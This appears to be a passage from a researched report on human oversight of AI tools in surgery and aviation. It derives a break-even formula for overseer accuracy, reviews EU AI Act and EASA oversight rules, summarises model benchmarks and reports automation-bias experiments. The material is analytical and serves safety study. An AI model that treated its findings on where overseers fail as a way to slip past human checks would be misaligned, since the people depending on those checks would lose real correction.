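A short calculation shows how good an overseer has to be. It uses five quantities:

- *e*, the system's error rate, is the share of its outputs that are wrong.
- *h* is the overseer's hit rate.
- *c* is the chance that an intervention corrects the error.
- *f* is the overseer's false-alarm rate.
- *q* is the chance that a needless override makes a right result wrong.

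The overseer corrects a share *hc* of the wrong outputs, so *e*(1 − *hc*) remain wrong. They also reject a share *f* of the right outputs and spoil some of those, which adds (1 − *e*)*fq*. Together these give the joint error rate:

joint error = *e*(1 − *hc*) + (1 − *e*)*fq*

Without an overseer, the error rate is *e*. Oversight therefore reduces errors only if it corrects more than it spoils:

*ehc* > (1 − *e*)*fq*

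Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 2% of them are wrong. An overseer who rejects half of the 20 wrong outputs and corrects 90% of the ones rejected removes nine errors. If every needless override turns a correct output into an error, wrongly rejecting nine of the 980 correct outputs cancels that gain. The overseer therefore reduces total errors only if the false-alarm rate stays below about 0.9%. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, the limit for the same overseer is about 11%.

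With a false-alarm rate of 5%, this overseer would cut the poor system's error rate from 20% to 15% but raise the good system's from 2% to 6%.

The condition also shows how well the overseer must tell right outputs from wrong ones. The table keeps the other assumptions the same.

| System's error rate | False-alarm rate must stay below | How many times likelier the overseer must be to reject a wrong output than a right one |
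|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 4 |
| 5% | 2.4% | 21 |
| 2% | 0.9% | 54 |
| 0.1% | 0.045% | 1,110 |

This adds a numerical side to Bainbridge's argument. As the system improves, the overseer needs sharper judgement to improve on its output, but has fewer errors to learn from and less reason to stay alert. Being more suspicious doesn't solve the problem, because it usually raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

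These figures are strict because they assume that *q* is 1, but a needless override often does little damage. A surgeon who doubts a correct label and clears away more tissue before cutting may lose only a few minutes. If only one needless override in ten spoils the result, the overseer of the 2% system can have a false-alarm rate as high as about 9%. It therefore helps if overseers can take a milder step, such as asking a colleague, before they replace the output.

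The formula also counts all errors equally. A pilot who needlessly abandons a landing wastes time and fuel, but landing on an occupied runway can kill people. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled result, oversight can break even with ten times as many false alarms. Gaube and colleagues include the severity of harm in their definition of effective oversight, so weighting errors by harm would bring the formula closer to that definition.

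The formula also leaves out the effort of checking. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. The formula also compares the person and system together only with the system alone, not with the person alone. If the person alone would be wrong 10% of the time and the system 20%, a joint error rate of 15% is better than relying on the system alone but worse than not using it.

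### Overseers who see only the system's display

An overseer's independent information matters more than their diligence. If the display looks the same whether the output is right or wrong, the overseer can only guess and will reject right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so *h* equals *f*. With *c* at 90% and *q* at 1, oversight would then reduce errors only if the system were wrong more than about 53% of the time. The real threshold is probably higher, because an overseer without independent information is unlikely to correct 90% of the errors they reject.

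In the theatre example, a manager could study the schedule for an hour and find nothing wrong, because the adhesions are not on the screen. The nurse has the advantage of private information, meaning relevant facts that the person has and the system lacks.

A display can still reveal some errors. Anyone can see that 540 minutes of surgery do not fit into 480, or that two labels on an image contradict each other. An explanation of how the software reached its answer can also help indirectly. If the software has no record of adhesions, they cannot appear in the explanation, but a line showing that the software allowed the standard 90 minutes might prompt the nurse to object.

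Several of the cues that Gaube and colleagues list as useful for overseers come from outside the AI's output, such as disagreement with a valid external benchmark and signs that current conditions differ from those in training. A pilot might check the output against the view from the window or a call from a controller. A remote supervisor who sees only the aircraft's own sensor data lacks some of these checks.

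### Time to harm

A good overseer with the right information may still be too slow. If noticing, diagnosing and acting take eight seconds and the damage happens in five, *c* is zero. The joint error rate is then *e* + (1 − *e*)*fq*, which cannot be lower than the system's own error rate, because the overseer cannot prevent the harm but can still turn a correct result into a wrong one.

Bainbridge therefore concluded that manual shutdown is reasonable if a plant can run safely for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If the plant can fail within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response. Where engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she argued against building the plant. If a failure develops at an intermediate speed, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised on a realistic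 simulator.

In surgery, the time to intervene often runs out at a step that nobody can undo, such as cutting a duct. With an overlay that labels anatomy, the surgeon controls the pace and can stop before the cut. A robot that cuts by itself sets the pace unless its designers make it wait for approval, which gives the overseer time but slows the operation. Bainbridge recognised the same trade-off in industrial plants. If a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when this is less efficient.

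### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that overseers must be able to stop the system or override its decision. Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

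These duties cover most of the conditions in the Dagstuhl framework, but they rest on some doubtful assumptions. Endsley argued that even developers often don't know what a machine-learning system bases its outputs on, so users may struggle to understand its limitations. People who know about automation bias can also fail to resist it, as when a radiologist accepts a wrong report at the end of a long shift.

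Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point to an uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers for mitigating automation bias. This is awkward in practice because the provider designs the screen and the warnings, the hospital decides how many cases each doctor must check in an hour, and either can undermine the other's efforts to reduce the bias.

### Which tools the Act covers, and when

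These duties do not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

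Surgical devices come under the later date. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk use. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, lawmakers rejected a proposal to move medical devices to a part of the Act known as Section B. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* explains that the same requirements would still have applied to developers after the move, but through medical device law instead of directly.

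The Act covers operational software less consistently. The Commission's list of high-risk uses includes tools for managing workers, so an AI tool that assigns shifts could fall under the December 2027 date. The list does not include ordinary stock ordering. Wilson and colleagues note that the Act defines AI partly by autonomy and adaptiveness, so an optimiser that solves fixed equations may not meet the definition.

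Aircraft systems are in Section B, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, and the requirements for high-risk AI have to be applied to aviation through that law. The August 2028 deadline therefore does not apply to AI in the cockpit.

### EASA's proposal for aviation

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and they apply to two of the agency's levels of AI. EASA (2026) defined these in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities:

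- *Level 1* systems assist people by supporting how they gather information, analyse it or make decisions.
- *Level 2* systems cooperate or collaborate with people, and make decisions or take actions automatically under human oversight.

The difference matters for the overseer because a Level 2 system may act unless the pilot objects in time. This proposal does not cover Level 3, which is advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time.

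The proposal is not yet law. Ryan reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

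EASA told Halldale that its proposal would initially limit how safety-critical an AI system can be, and would ban safety-related systems from learning while in service. Developers could still update a model, but only through a controlled and documented process. This partly addresses Endsley's worry about systems that change without their users realising, though pilots would still need to learn what each update had changed.

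The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and cautioned against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This rule would keep pilots in control of each decision, but it would not make them better at recognising bad advice. The association warns that an AI system may invent an answer outside its operational design domain without alerting the user.

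EASA acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, but the same 2026 paper suggests that approved organisations may not need to qualify an AI tool (formally show that it is fit for its purpose) if someone or something fully and independently verifies its outputs. This makes the quality of the verification critical. A reviewer who starts from the tool's answer and has no other source of information is not independent in the sense the break-even calculation requires.

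### Whether anyone must measure the overseers

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum hit rate, maximum false-alarm rate or response time. It also does not require providers or deployers to measure any of these in the people overseeing the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether the requirement is met. Gaube and colleagues agree that the criteria are hard to turn into tests. A provider can demonstrate a stop button and a hospital can produce training records, but neither shows that a tired doctor would stop the system in time.

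EASA's proposal goes further on measurement, but mainly for the AI system. The agency told Halldale that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Its suggested questions for regulators include whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, but its published summaries of the proposal do not mention a required score for the pilot or controller.

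Researchers have measured how well surgeons, pilots and controllers perform as overseers. A tester can mix known errors with correct outputs, keep the workload realistic, and record what the person rejects and how quickly. Bainbridge cautioned against doing this on a working system because operators who meet artificial failures will stop trusting it. Airlines already test pilots in simulators, where planted errors do not reduce trust in the real aircraft. Many hospitals and warehouses would have to build an equivalent to find out how many errors their overseers catch.

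## Tests of what AI systems perceive

How much an overseer has to catch depends on how often the tool is wrong and about what. Researchers estimate this by testing the tool alone. They give it a video, a radio call or a simulated task and compare its output with an answer key, usually written by experts. Most of the recent tests described here concern surgery, and they cover perception and comprehension much better than projection.

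### Recognising instruments

SurgKnowBench, published in November 2026, is a broad test of how well general-purpose models interpret surgical video. In *How to "train" a surgeon?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) built it from 11 public datasets covering seven kinds of operation. They tested 17 multimodal models on seven tasks without first training them on those tasks.

One of the simpler tasks was to name the instruments in view. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 26.1% on a measure that penalises both missed instruments and false reports and gives rare instruments the same weight as common ones. A program that always gave the most common answer would have scored 13.5%. When the models also had to draw a box around each instrument, the best score was 22.7%.

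These scores probably understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The test included only two proprietary models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both small versions that their developers sell as cheaper options. The other 15 were open models with at most 78 billion parameters. Larger models within these families did not always do better, so size alone may not solve the problem, but the test does not show the limits of frontier models.

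General models do much better on exam pictures. Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026), in *Performance of multimodal large language models on image-based surgical anatomy, anatomical pathology*, gave four models 208 image questions from a medical degree. The researchers removed the accompanying text, and ChatGPT-5.1 still answered 75.5% correctly. But only about a fifth of the questions were on surgical anatomy, and examiners tend to choose clear pictures, whereas a camera inside the abdomen often shows smoke, blood and half-hidden instruments.

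Training a model on the task can matter more than its size. *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI* tested vision-language models on finding tools in neurosurgery videos, using state-of-the-art methods from 2026. The models performed poorly despite their billions of parameters. According to Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room*, the researchers got much better results from small models trained for particular tasks. Those models need specially prepared surgical video, which is expensive and hard to obtain.

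One AI tool's display can also interfere with another tool's perception. The pilot study *Large Language Model-Driven Analysis and Report Generation of Endoscopy Videos* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on five recordings of stomach examinations, each with and without the overlay of a separate detection program. Its accuracy on anatomical landmarks was 55% without the overlay and 33% with it. Five patients are too few for a reliable estimate, but hospitals that feed one tool's display into another should test the combination.

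### Questions that give away the answer

A model can score well on questions about a picture without using the picture. For example, surgeons use bipolar forceps mainly to seal bleeding vessels, so a model asked what "the bipolar" is doing can guess the answer from the name.

*SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for this shortcut by asking each question about a frame in two ways. One version named the instrument or tissue. The other marked it with a red box or an arrow, or described it, for example as the tool in the operator's right hand. The researchers fine-tuned five models on the questions with names. Their accuracy was between 3.7 and 8 percentage points lower on the questions without names. The most accurate model, PaliGemma2, fell from 77.6% to 73.9%.

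Unfamiliar wording may account for part of this drop, because the models had trained only on questions with names. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. When Shin and colleagues removed the picture, performance on questions about actions and their targets hardly changed, so the models were relying mainly on the text for those questions.

The general-purpose models in this study had only 7 to 10 billion parameters, so larger ones may rely less on the wording. Even so, any high score on older sets of surgical questions may partly reflect questions that contain their own answers, which a model would not be given in an operating theatre.

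### Understanding actions and phases

Comprehension requires a model to relate what it detects to the operation. In one SurgKnowBench test of this, models had to name an instrument, what it was doing and the tissue it was acting on, and all scored below 5%. In another, they had to name the phase of the operation. The best model averaged 24.8%, less than the 29.9% it would have scored by always naming the most common phase.

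In a test of expert judgement, models graded the critical view of safety, the three conditions surgeons check before cutting in gallbladder removal, in 96 cases. InternVL2.5-8B agreed with the experts 71.2% of the time, but only because it gave each condition its most common grade in every case, so its agreement beyond chance was zero. An overseer who knew only the 71.2% figure would trust the model far too much. GPT-4o-mini made a more dangerous mistake, often marking conditions as achieved when the experts had given low grades.

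Consistent ratings do not prove that a model understands what it sees, either. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably* (Mushtaq, Alsafi and Brady, 2026), models rated photographs of ten wounds stitched by five trainees, half before a course and half after it. The models gave repeatable ratings but failed to detect the trainees' improvement.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models did better when they could search a library of surgical textbooks, guidelines, tutorial videos and case records, and use general tools for examining images. These resources narrowed the gap mainly on perception tasks. Models remained weak at precise localisation and expert-style grading, so missing textbook knowledge was probably not the main cause.

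### Scoring the critical view of safety

Models trained for this one check do considerably better. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run by SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons. The organisers collected 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries. Thirteen teams trained models on 700 of the videos, and the organisers tested the models on the other 300. Each video covered the 90 seconds before the surgeon clipped the duct or artery, and three trained raters judged whether it met each condition.

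The main score was mean average precision. The model's confidence that each frame meets a condition determines the frame's rank, and the score is higher when the frames that do meet it rank nearer the top. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores roughly the percentage of frames that meet the condition.

The best team scored 69.1, compared with 59.1 for an existing method that the organisers retrained as a baseline. The team scored 85.3 on whether the surgeon had cleared the hepatocystic triangle, but only 56.7 on whether exactly two structures entered the gallbladder, which is the condition most directly related to the danger of cutting the wrong duct.

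Performance also dropped when conditions changed. The organisers scored each model separately on ten subsets of the test videos, which differed in features such as country, camera maker or use of a robot. The most robust model scored 68.8 overall but 59.1 on its second-worst subset, the score the organisers used to rank the models. A hospital's own results could therefore be well below the published average.

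The organisers separately tested whether a model's stated confidence matched the raters' uncertainty. The most accurate team ranked ninth of 13 on this measure. A hospital that wants a tool to abstain in doubtful cases therefore cannot choose one by accuracy alone.

Alapatt and colleagues conclude that the top systems are approaching expert level. However, they compare the systems with a hypothetical expert who agrees with the raters when they are unanimous and otherwise always sides with the outvoted rater. This is a low bar, because a real surgeon would do better.

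The clips also make the task easier than it would be in practice. The organisers left out operations in which the surgeon changed strategy because conditions were unsafe, as well as clips without a clear view for the full 90 seconds. The six patients in Kumar and colleagues' study whose surgeon could not achieve the view would not have qualified, though a warning might matter most for such patients.

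In the remaining video clips, the surgeon always went on to clip the duct or artery, yet the raters found the two-structures condition satisfied in only 413 of the 1,000. A tool that matched the raters' judgements perfectly would issue a warning in more than half of these operations. Since bile duct injuries are rare, nearly all of its warnings would come during operations that ended safely, and surgeons might soon ignore them.

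### General-purpose models on the same check

Park, Jeon and colleagues (2026) present ZEN, a foundation model from Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, in *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures*. They trained it on 4.3 million frames from more than 4,780 videos of over 21 kinds of operation. They compared it with earlier surgical foundation models on 20 tasks, including recognising phases, outlining organs and estimating depth. After fine-tuning, ZEN came first on nearly all of the 15 tasks that had training examples, with an average score of 0.603, compared with 0.550 for the next best model.

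ZEN was the best available model across many tasks, but it still had difficulty with the critical view of safety. Its mean average precision on this task was 38.6, statistically indistinguishable from an earlier model's 38.2.

Proprietary models had similar difficulties in February 2026. *Sum-of-Checks* (You, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini on 791 frames. The models scored between 28 and 31 when asked directly about each condition. The researchers then worked with surgeons to split each condition into smaller checks, such as whether an instrument blocks the view, and added up the answers with fixed weights. This raised the scores to between 34 and 37.

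The models were reliable on whether the camera had a good view but erratic on the anatomy. In one example, the surgeon had cleared the hepatocystic triangle, but Claude Opus 4.5 answered that a sheet of fat or fibrous tissue still covered it. The model still reached the correct overall score, a pass, because it gave enough positive answers about the visible liver and the quality of the view. A surgeon could find this error because the method records each answer separately.

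The scores of 69, 39 and 37 come from different datasets, so they are not directly comparable. Even a random ranking scores higher on a dataset in which more frames meet the conditions. The answer keys are also uncertain. Alapatt and colleagues report that their three raters sometimes split two to one on each condition, particularly in borderline cases. Some of a model's apparent errors may therefore be cases on which surgeons would also disagree.

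### Following an operation and predicting what comes next

A useful assistant would have to keep track of a whole operation and speak up at the right time. Streaming models process video as it arrives, and some now narrate surgery live. *SurgStreamer* (2026) tested whether such models could also watch for particular combinations of instruments, actions and phases during gallbladder removal. Fine-tuning reduced the models' failures but did not eliminate them, and in one example two of the fine-tuned models gave no response at all.

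The researchers got better results from a system that keeps a running estimate of the tools, actions and phase of the operation, and checks each request against that estimate. This makes the monitoring more dependable, but the estimate has a fixed vocabulary, so the system cannot record, for example, the anaesthetist's report that the patient's blood pressure is falling.

An alert's timing matters as much as its content, because a correct warning about a cut is useless once the surgeon has made it. *SurgStream* (2026) describes a test that gives each alert an earliest acceptable time and a deadline. The tasks include reminding the team to prepare for the next phase before it begins, which is a simple form of projection.

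Even people cannot recover every fact from surgical video. The annotators of *HeiCo-FOCUS* (2026), a dataset for testing models on long surgical recordings, struggled to keep track of sponges. Some sponges reappeared after they seemed to have left the patient's body, and long blue screens interrupted some recordings. In the operating theatre, nurses count the sponges, so the team has information that the recording lacks.

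A more indirect way to test projection is to have a model generate a video of a procedure and check whether the events make clinical sense. *REMEDY* (2026) applied a strict standard of clinical success to several video generators, and the best model overall met it in only 14.7% of operating-room scenes. Typical faults were leaving out a required action and moving a tool with no visible effect on the tissue.

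The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3 can fake surgical videos* reports a similar test of an earlier model. More than 93% of Veo 3's errors were in medical logic, such as invented tools and impossible tissue responses, and few were in image quality. Telling the model the type of operation and the exact phase did not consistently help. These tests may understate how well models project what happens next, because a model might correctly predict bleeding in words but be unable to draw it convincingly.

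### Robots that act on what they detect

Researchers can test a robot by whether it completes a task, so experts don't need to agree on labels. Sun, He and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVLA-Bench*, tested four models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements: OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA, all released in 2024 or 2025. They fine-tuned the models for surgery and gave each one 50 attempts at eight tasks in a simulator.

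| Simulated task | Best model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up gauze | π0.5 | 78% |
| Pick up a needle | π0.5 and SmolVLA | 8% |
| Cauterise a target site | OpenVLA | 76% |
| Pick up gauze with similar objects nearby | π0.5 | 36% |
| Pick up a needle with similar objects nearby | π0.5 | 10% |
| Clip the specified blood vessel | OpenVLA | 72% |
| Pick up an object and place it elsewhere | π0 | 56% |
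| Fetch gauze and place it on a bleeding site | π0 | 2% |

No model did well on every task in the table. OpenVLA usually clipped the right vessel but failed every attempt at the two longer tasks in the last rows. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the camera's narrow view, in which instruments and tissue often hide one another and depth is hard to judge.

SmolVLA never picked up the gauze when it was trained on several tasks together, but it succeeded 82% of the time when it was trained only on picking up the gauze. The low scores therefore reflect training one model on many tasks, as well as the difficulty of surgery.

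A robot designed around one procedure has done much better. *SRT-H* (2025) describes a Johns Hopkins University system that carried out a step of gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, succeeding every time without human intervention. One part of its software plans in ordinary language and issues instructions, including corrections, and another turns them into movements. This arrangement helped the robot recover from its mistakes. New Atlas' *World's first robot surgery* reports that the robot was slower than surgeons but achieved comparable results.

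Eight successes are too few to show that the robot is safe. A robot that failed three times in ten would have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058). Surgeons injure the bile duct in fewer than 1 in 100 keyhole gallbladder removals, so a fair comparison with the robot would need many hundreds of operations. An organ outside the body also does not bleed or move as the patient breathes. SRT-H shows that a robot can complete a surgical step and correct itself, but only in favourable conditions.

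Other robots have operated on live animals. The STAR robot, from the same group, performed keyhole surgery on a live pig in 2022, but staff marked the tissue and the robot followed a set plan. In December 2025, the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) announced that its robot had automated several surgical tasks in live animals. CUHK's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025) says the robot relies purely on visual input. This is a harder test of perception than operating on marked tissue, but a robot that uses only vision has no direct access to the patient's history or what the team is saying.

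### Radio calls in air traffic control

In aviation, two recent studies tested whether language models could understand or produce controllers' radio calls. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) weighted errors by their likely consequences, because a misheard runway matters far more than a missed greeting. The weights were based on a survey of five licensed controllers.

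If a controller tells an aircraft to give way to a vehicle, a model that gets the instruction and the callsign right but the vehicle wrong scores about 0.6 out of 1. It scores 0 if it gets the type of instruction wrong, because giving way is a high-risk action. A stricter version of the score gives 0 for any error in the instruction or its critical details.

The researchers tested 11 models on 1,000 transcribed calls from Singapore's Changi Airport. A preview of Gemini 3 Flash had the highest weighted score, 0.69. GPT-5.1 had the highest strict score, with 42% of calls fully correct. The leading models nearly always identified the callsign. Runways were harder, and some models identified fewer than one in five correctly.

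Not all the errors in the other 58% of calls were dangerous, because the strict score also penalises a model for missing the controller's name in a greeting. The models also received each call on its own, while a controller hears the whole exchange. But response time would be a problem in live use, because the two Gemini models took about 15 seconds per call and GPT-5.1 took four.

When the system had to recognise speech first, GPT-4o-mini's weighted score fell from 0.45 on written transcripts to 0.07 at best, and its strict score fell from 0.16 to zero. The model could not recover a callsign that the speech recogniser had lost, so failures of perception led to failures of comprehension. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, and the researchers used general-purpose speech recognisers such as Whisper. A recogniser trained on controllers' speech might do much better.

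Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models play the controller, using a transcript of a real light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay. They gave the models the pilot's calls one at a time and compared the replies with the real controller's. Their main measure, ROUGE-L, scores from 0 to 1 how much of the reference wording appears in the reply in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.31.

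A correct reply can have a low ROUGE-L score, because a controller can give the same instruction in different words. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.5 grade a selection of the most similar replies from 1 to 5. The models averaged about 4.1 for handling callsigns but 2.1 for giving the right instruction. A human expert who graded 180 of the replies scored them about a point higher, but also found correctness the weakest area. Fluent replies with wrong instructions are hard to oversee because a listener may mistake fluency for competence.

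Errors also built up over the conversation under the longest and most restrictive prompt. Models began answering "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction, and then repeated it. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controller's, the average ROUGE-L for this prompt rose from 0.16 to 0.22, and all nine models improved. But across all five prompts together, the replacement made no significant difference to ROUGE-L. It also led models to invent more details, such as wind readings, apparently because they were imitating the real controller's calls.

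The most important limitation is that the models had only the prompt and the conversation, while the real controller knew about the surrounding traffic and current weather. Some of the models' wrong instructions were therefore failures of perception caused by missing inputs, which a better language model would not necessarily correct. Ghazanfari and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend connecting models to live operational data. For now, they would keep the models out of the control loop and use them to draft routine calls or support training.

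AISA, a European project on machine situation awareness in en-route control, aims for this wider picture. Tests of software that also predicts conflicts would cover all three of Endsley's levels, while the radio tests mainly cover comprehension.

### Facts missing from both the test and the answer key

A test of scheduling software can hide the same problem. Suppose a researcher describes the operating-theatre example in words, has a language model turn the description into an optimisation problem, and checks whether the resulting plan is the best one. This tests whether the model understands the description, for example whether it treats 480 minutes as a firm limit. But if the description leaves out the patient's adhesions, the answer key will leave them out too. A model that books five operations would then get full marks, even though the real theatre would run an hour late.

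A better test would give that fact only to a simulated nurse and score whether the model asks her about unusual patients. Simulated workplaces where an agent must gather information come closer to this, but they also need to score more than the final result, as Rahman and colleagues' case of the deleted experiment showed.

Tests on surgical video have the same gap. In the SAGES challenge, raters and models judged the 90-second clip. A model could therefore match the raters perfectly without the patient's blood test results. The score measures how well a model interprets the video and cannot show how much of the wider situation it misses.

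Tests in the operating theatre can reveal some of these gaps, but researchers use "real-time" for very different kinds of test. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* distinguishes between experiments on recorded video, "shadow mode" (the software analyses a live operation but the surgeon does not see its output) and live use on the surgeon's screen. It warns that treating these as equivalent would greatly overstate how ready the tools are. The live studies were small and mostly used selected patients. They also inconsistently reported delays, breakdowns, alert frequency and surgeons' overrides, all of which affect an overseer's chance of catching an error in time.

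## Experiments with surgeons, clinicians, pilots and controllers

Testing a tool on its own shows how often it is wrong, but researchers have to test people too to find out how many of its errors an overseer catches. Their experiments usually find that good advice helps people and bad advice misleads them, including experts. The experiments differ much more on how the benefits compare with the harm, partly because some researchers make a third of the outputs wrong, while others use a real tool that is seldom wrong.

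### Surgeons judging incision suggestions

Morais, Godbole and colleagues (2026) tested 19 surgeons on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays that suggested where to cut. The overlays were mock-ups, not the output of a machine-learning model. According to STITCHES's summary of the study, *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), the surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the right ones.

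Their hit rate, *h*, was therefore about 39%, and their false-alarm rate, *f*, about 23%. They were correct in 65.4% of their judgements. These figures imply about 231 judgements, 31% of them on wrong overlays. A surgeon who accepted every overlay would have been correct 69% of the time.

Signal-detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones, called *d*′ ("d prime"):

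*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For these surgeons, *z*(0.394) is about −0.27 and *z*(0.231) is about −0.74, so *d*′ is about 0.47. Someone who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often has a *d*′ of zero, and someone who rejects 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of right ones has a *d*′ of about 2.

The break-even condition gives the error rate above which such overseers reduce errors. If every rejected wrong overlay leads to a correct decision (*c* = 1), and every rejected right overlay leads to a wrong one (*q* = 1), the condition becomes:

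*e* > *f* / (*h* + *f*) ≈ 37%

These surgeons would therefore help only if the AI were wrong more than about 37% of the time. In the experiment it was wrong 31% of the time, so they scored worse than they would have by always accepting its output.

The assumption about *c* and *q* is very artificial, because a surgeon who rejects a good suggestion will often choose another safe place to cut. If only one needless rejection in ten led to a bad cut, the threshold would fall from 37% to about 6%. If surgeons also found a safe alternative to only half of the wrong suggestions they rejected, the threshold would be about 11%. The value of their oversight depends heavily on what they do after rejecting a suggestion, which the acceptance figures don't measure.

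The sample was also small. If the 71 judgements were independent, the true hit rate could plausibly be from 28% to 51%. Surgeons viewing still frames lacked cues they would have in an operation, where they can move the camera, pull on the tissue or ask a colleague. But the result is still poor for oversight, because the surgeons' only task was to judge the overlay.

### Radiologists, pathologists and experience

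An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how much experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system, which was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The suggestions used BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, reports that the radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8%, and the very experienced 45.5%.

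These figures can go directly into the break-even condition because they already reflect what the radiologists decided after rejecting the advice. The table compares them with the surgeons' figures, which still require the assumption that *c* and *q* are both 1.

| Overseers | Right when the advice was wrong | Right when the advice was right | Oversight reduces errors if the AI is wrong more often than |
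|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons judging overlays | 39% | 77% | 37% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | about 80% | 50% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 25% | about 80% | 45% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | about 80% | 31% |

The simulated AI was wrong in 30% of cases, so even the best group did only about as well as someone who copied every suggestion. However, these figures compare the radiologists' scores with good and bad advice, not with no advice, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of good advice. The calculation also counts any difference from the correct category as an error, although some would not change a patient's treatment.

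AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes another mammography experiment, in which six radiologists each read 200 examinations three times, with at least a month between readings. They read them once without AI, once with AI ratings, and once with AI ratings plus heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which made the errors plausible, and the radiologists often followed the incorrect ratings. Six readers are too few to reliably compare levels of experience.

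The measured rate of automation bias depends heavily on how researchers count it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI support. AI improved their performance overall, and the rate of automation bias was 7%, counting only cases in which a wrong suggestion overturned an expert's own earlier correct judgement. The 60.6% figure for surgeons counts every wrong overlay they accepted, including any that matched a mistake they would have made alone.

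The pathologists made some of their estimates under time pressure. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Pathologists with more professional experience tended to depend less on the AI. Pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an overseer's confidence is not good evidence of independent judgement.

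Wrong AI advice can also mislead people who have been trained to spot it. Patel's newsletter *AI-Rx* describes a trial in which 44 physicians had 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors. They then worked through six diagnostic cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three cases. Sánchez reports that the wrong advice still misled these physicians. Since all 44 had the training, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

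### Guidance that improved performance

Several experiments have found clear benefits, mostly with real AI tools and no planted errors. Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, tested an AI tool for gallbladder removal. Its neural network colours the surface of the gallbladder and an "alert zone" that includes the tissue around the bile duct. Ten trainee surgeons watched ten-second clips, half with the colouring and half without, and answered questions about the last frame.

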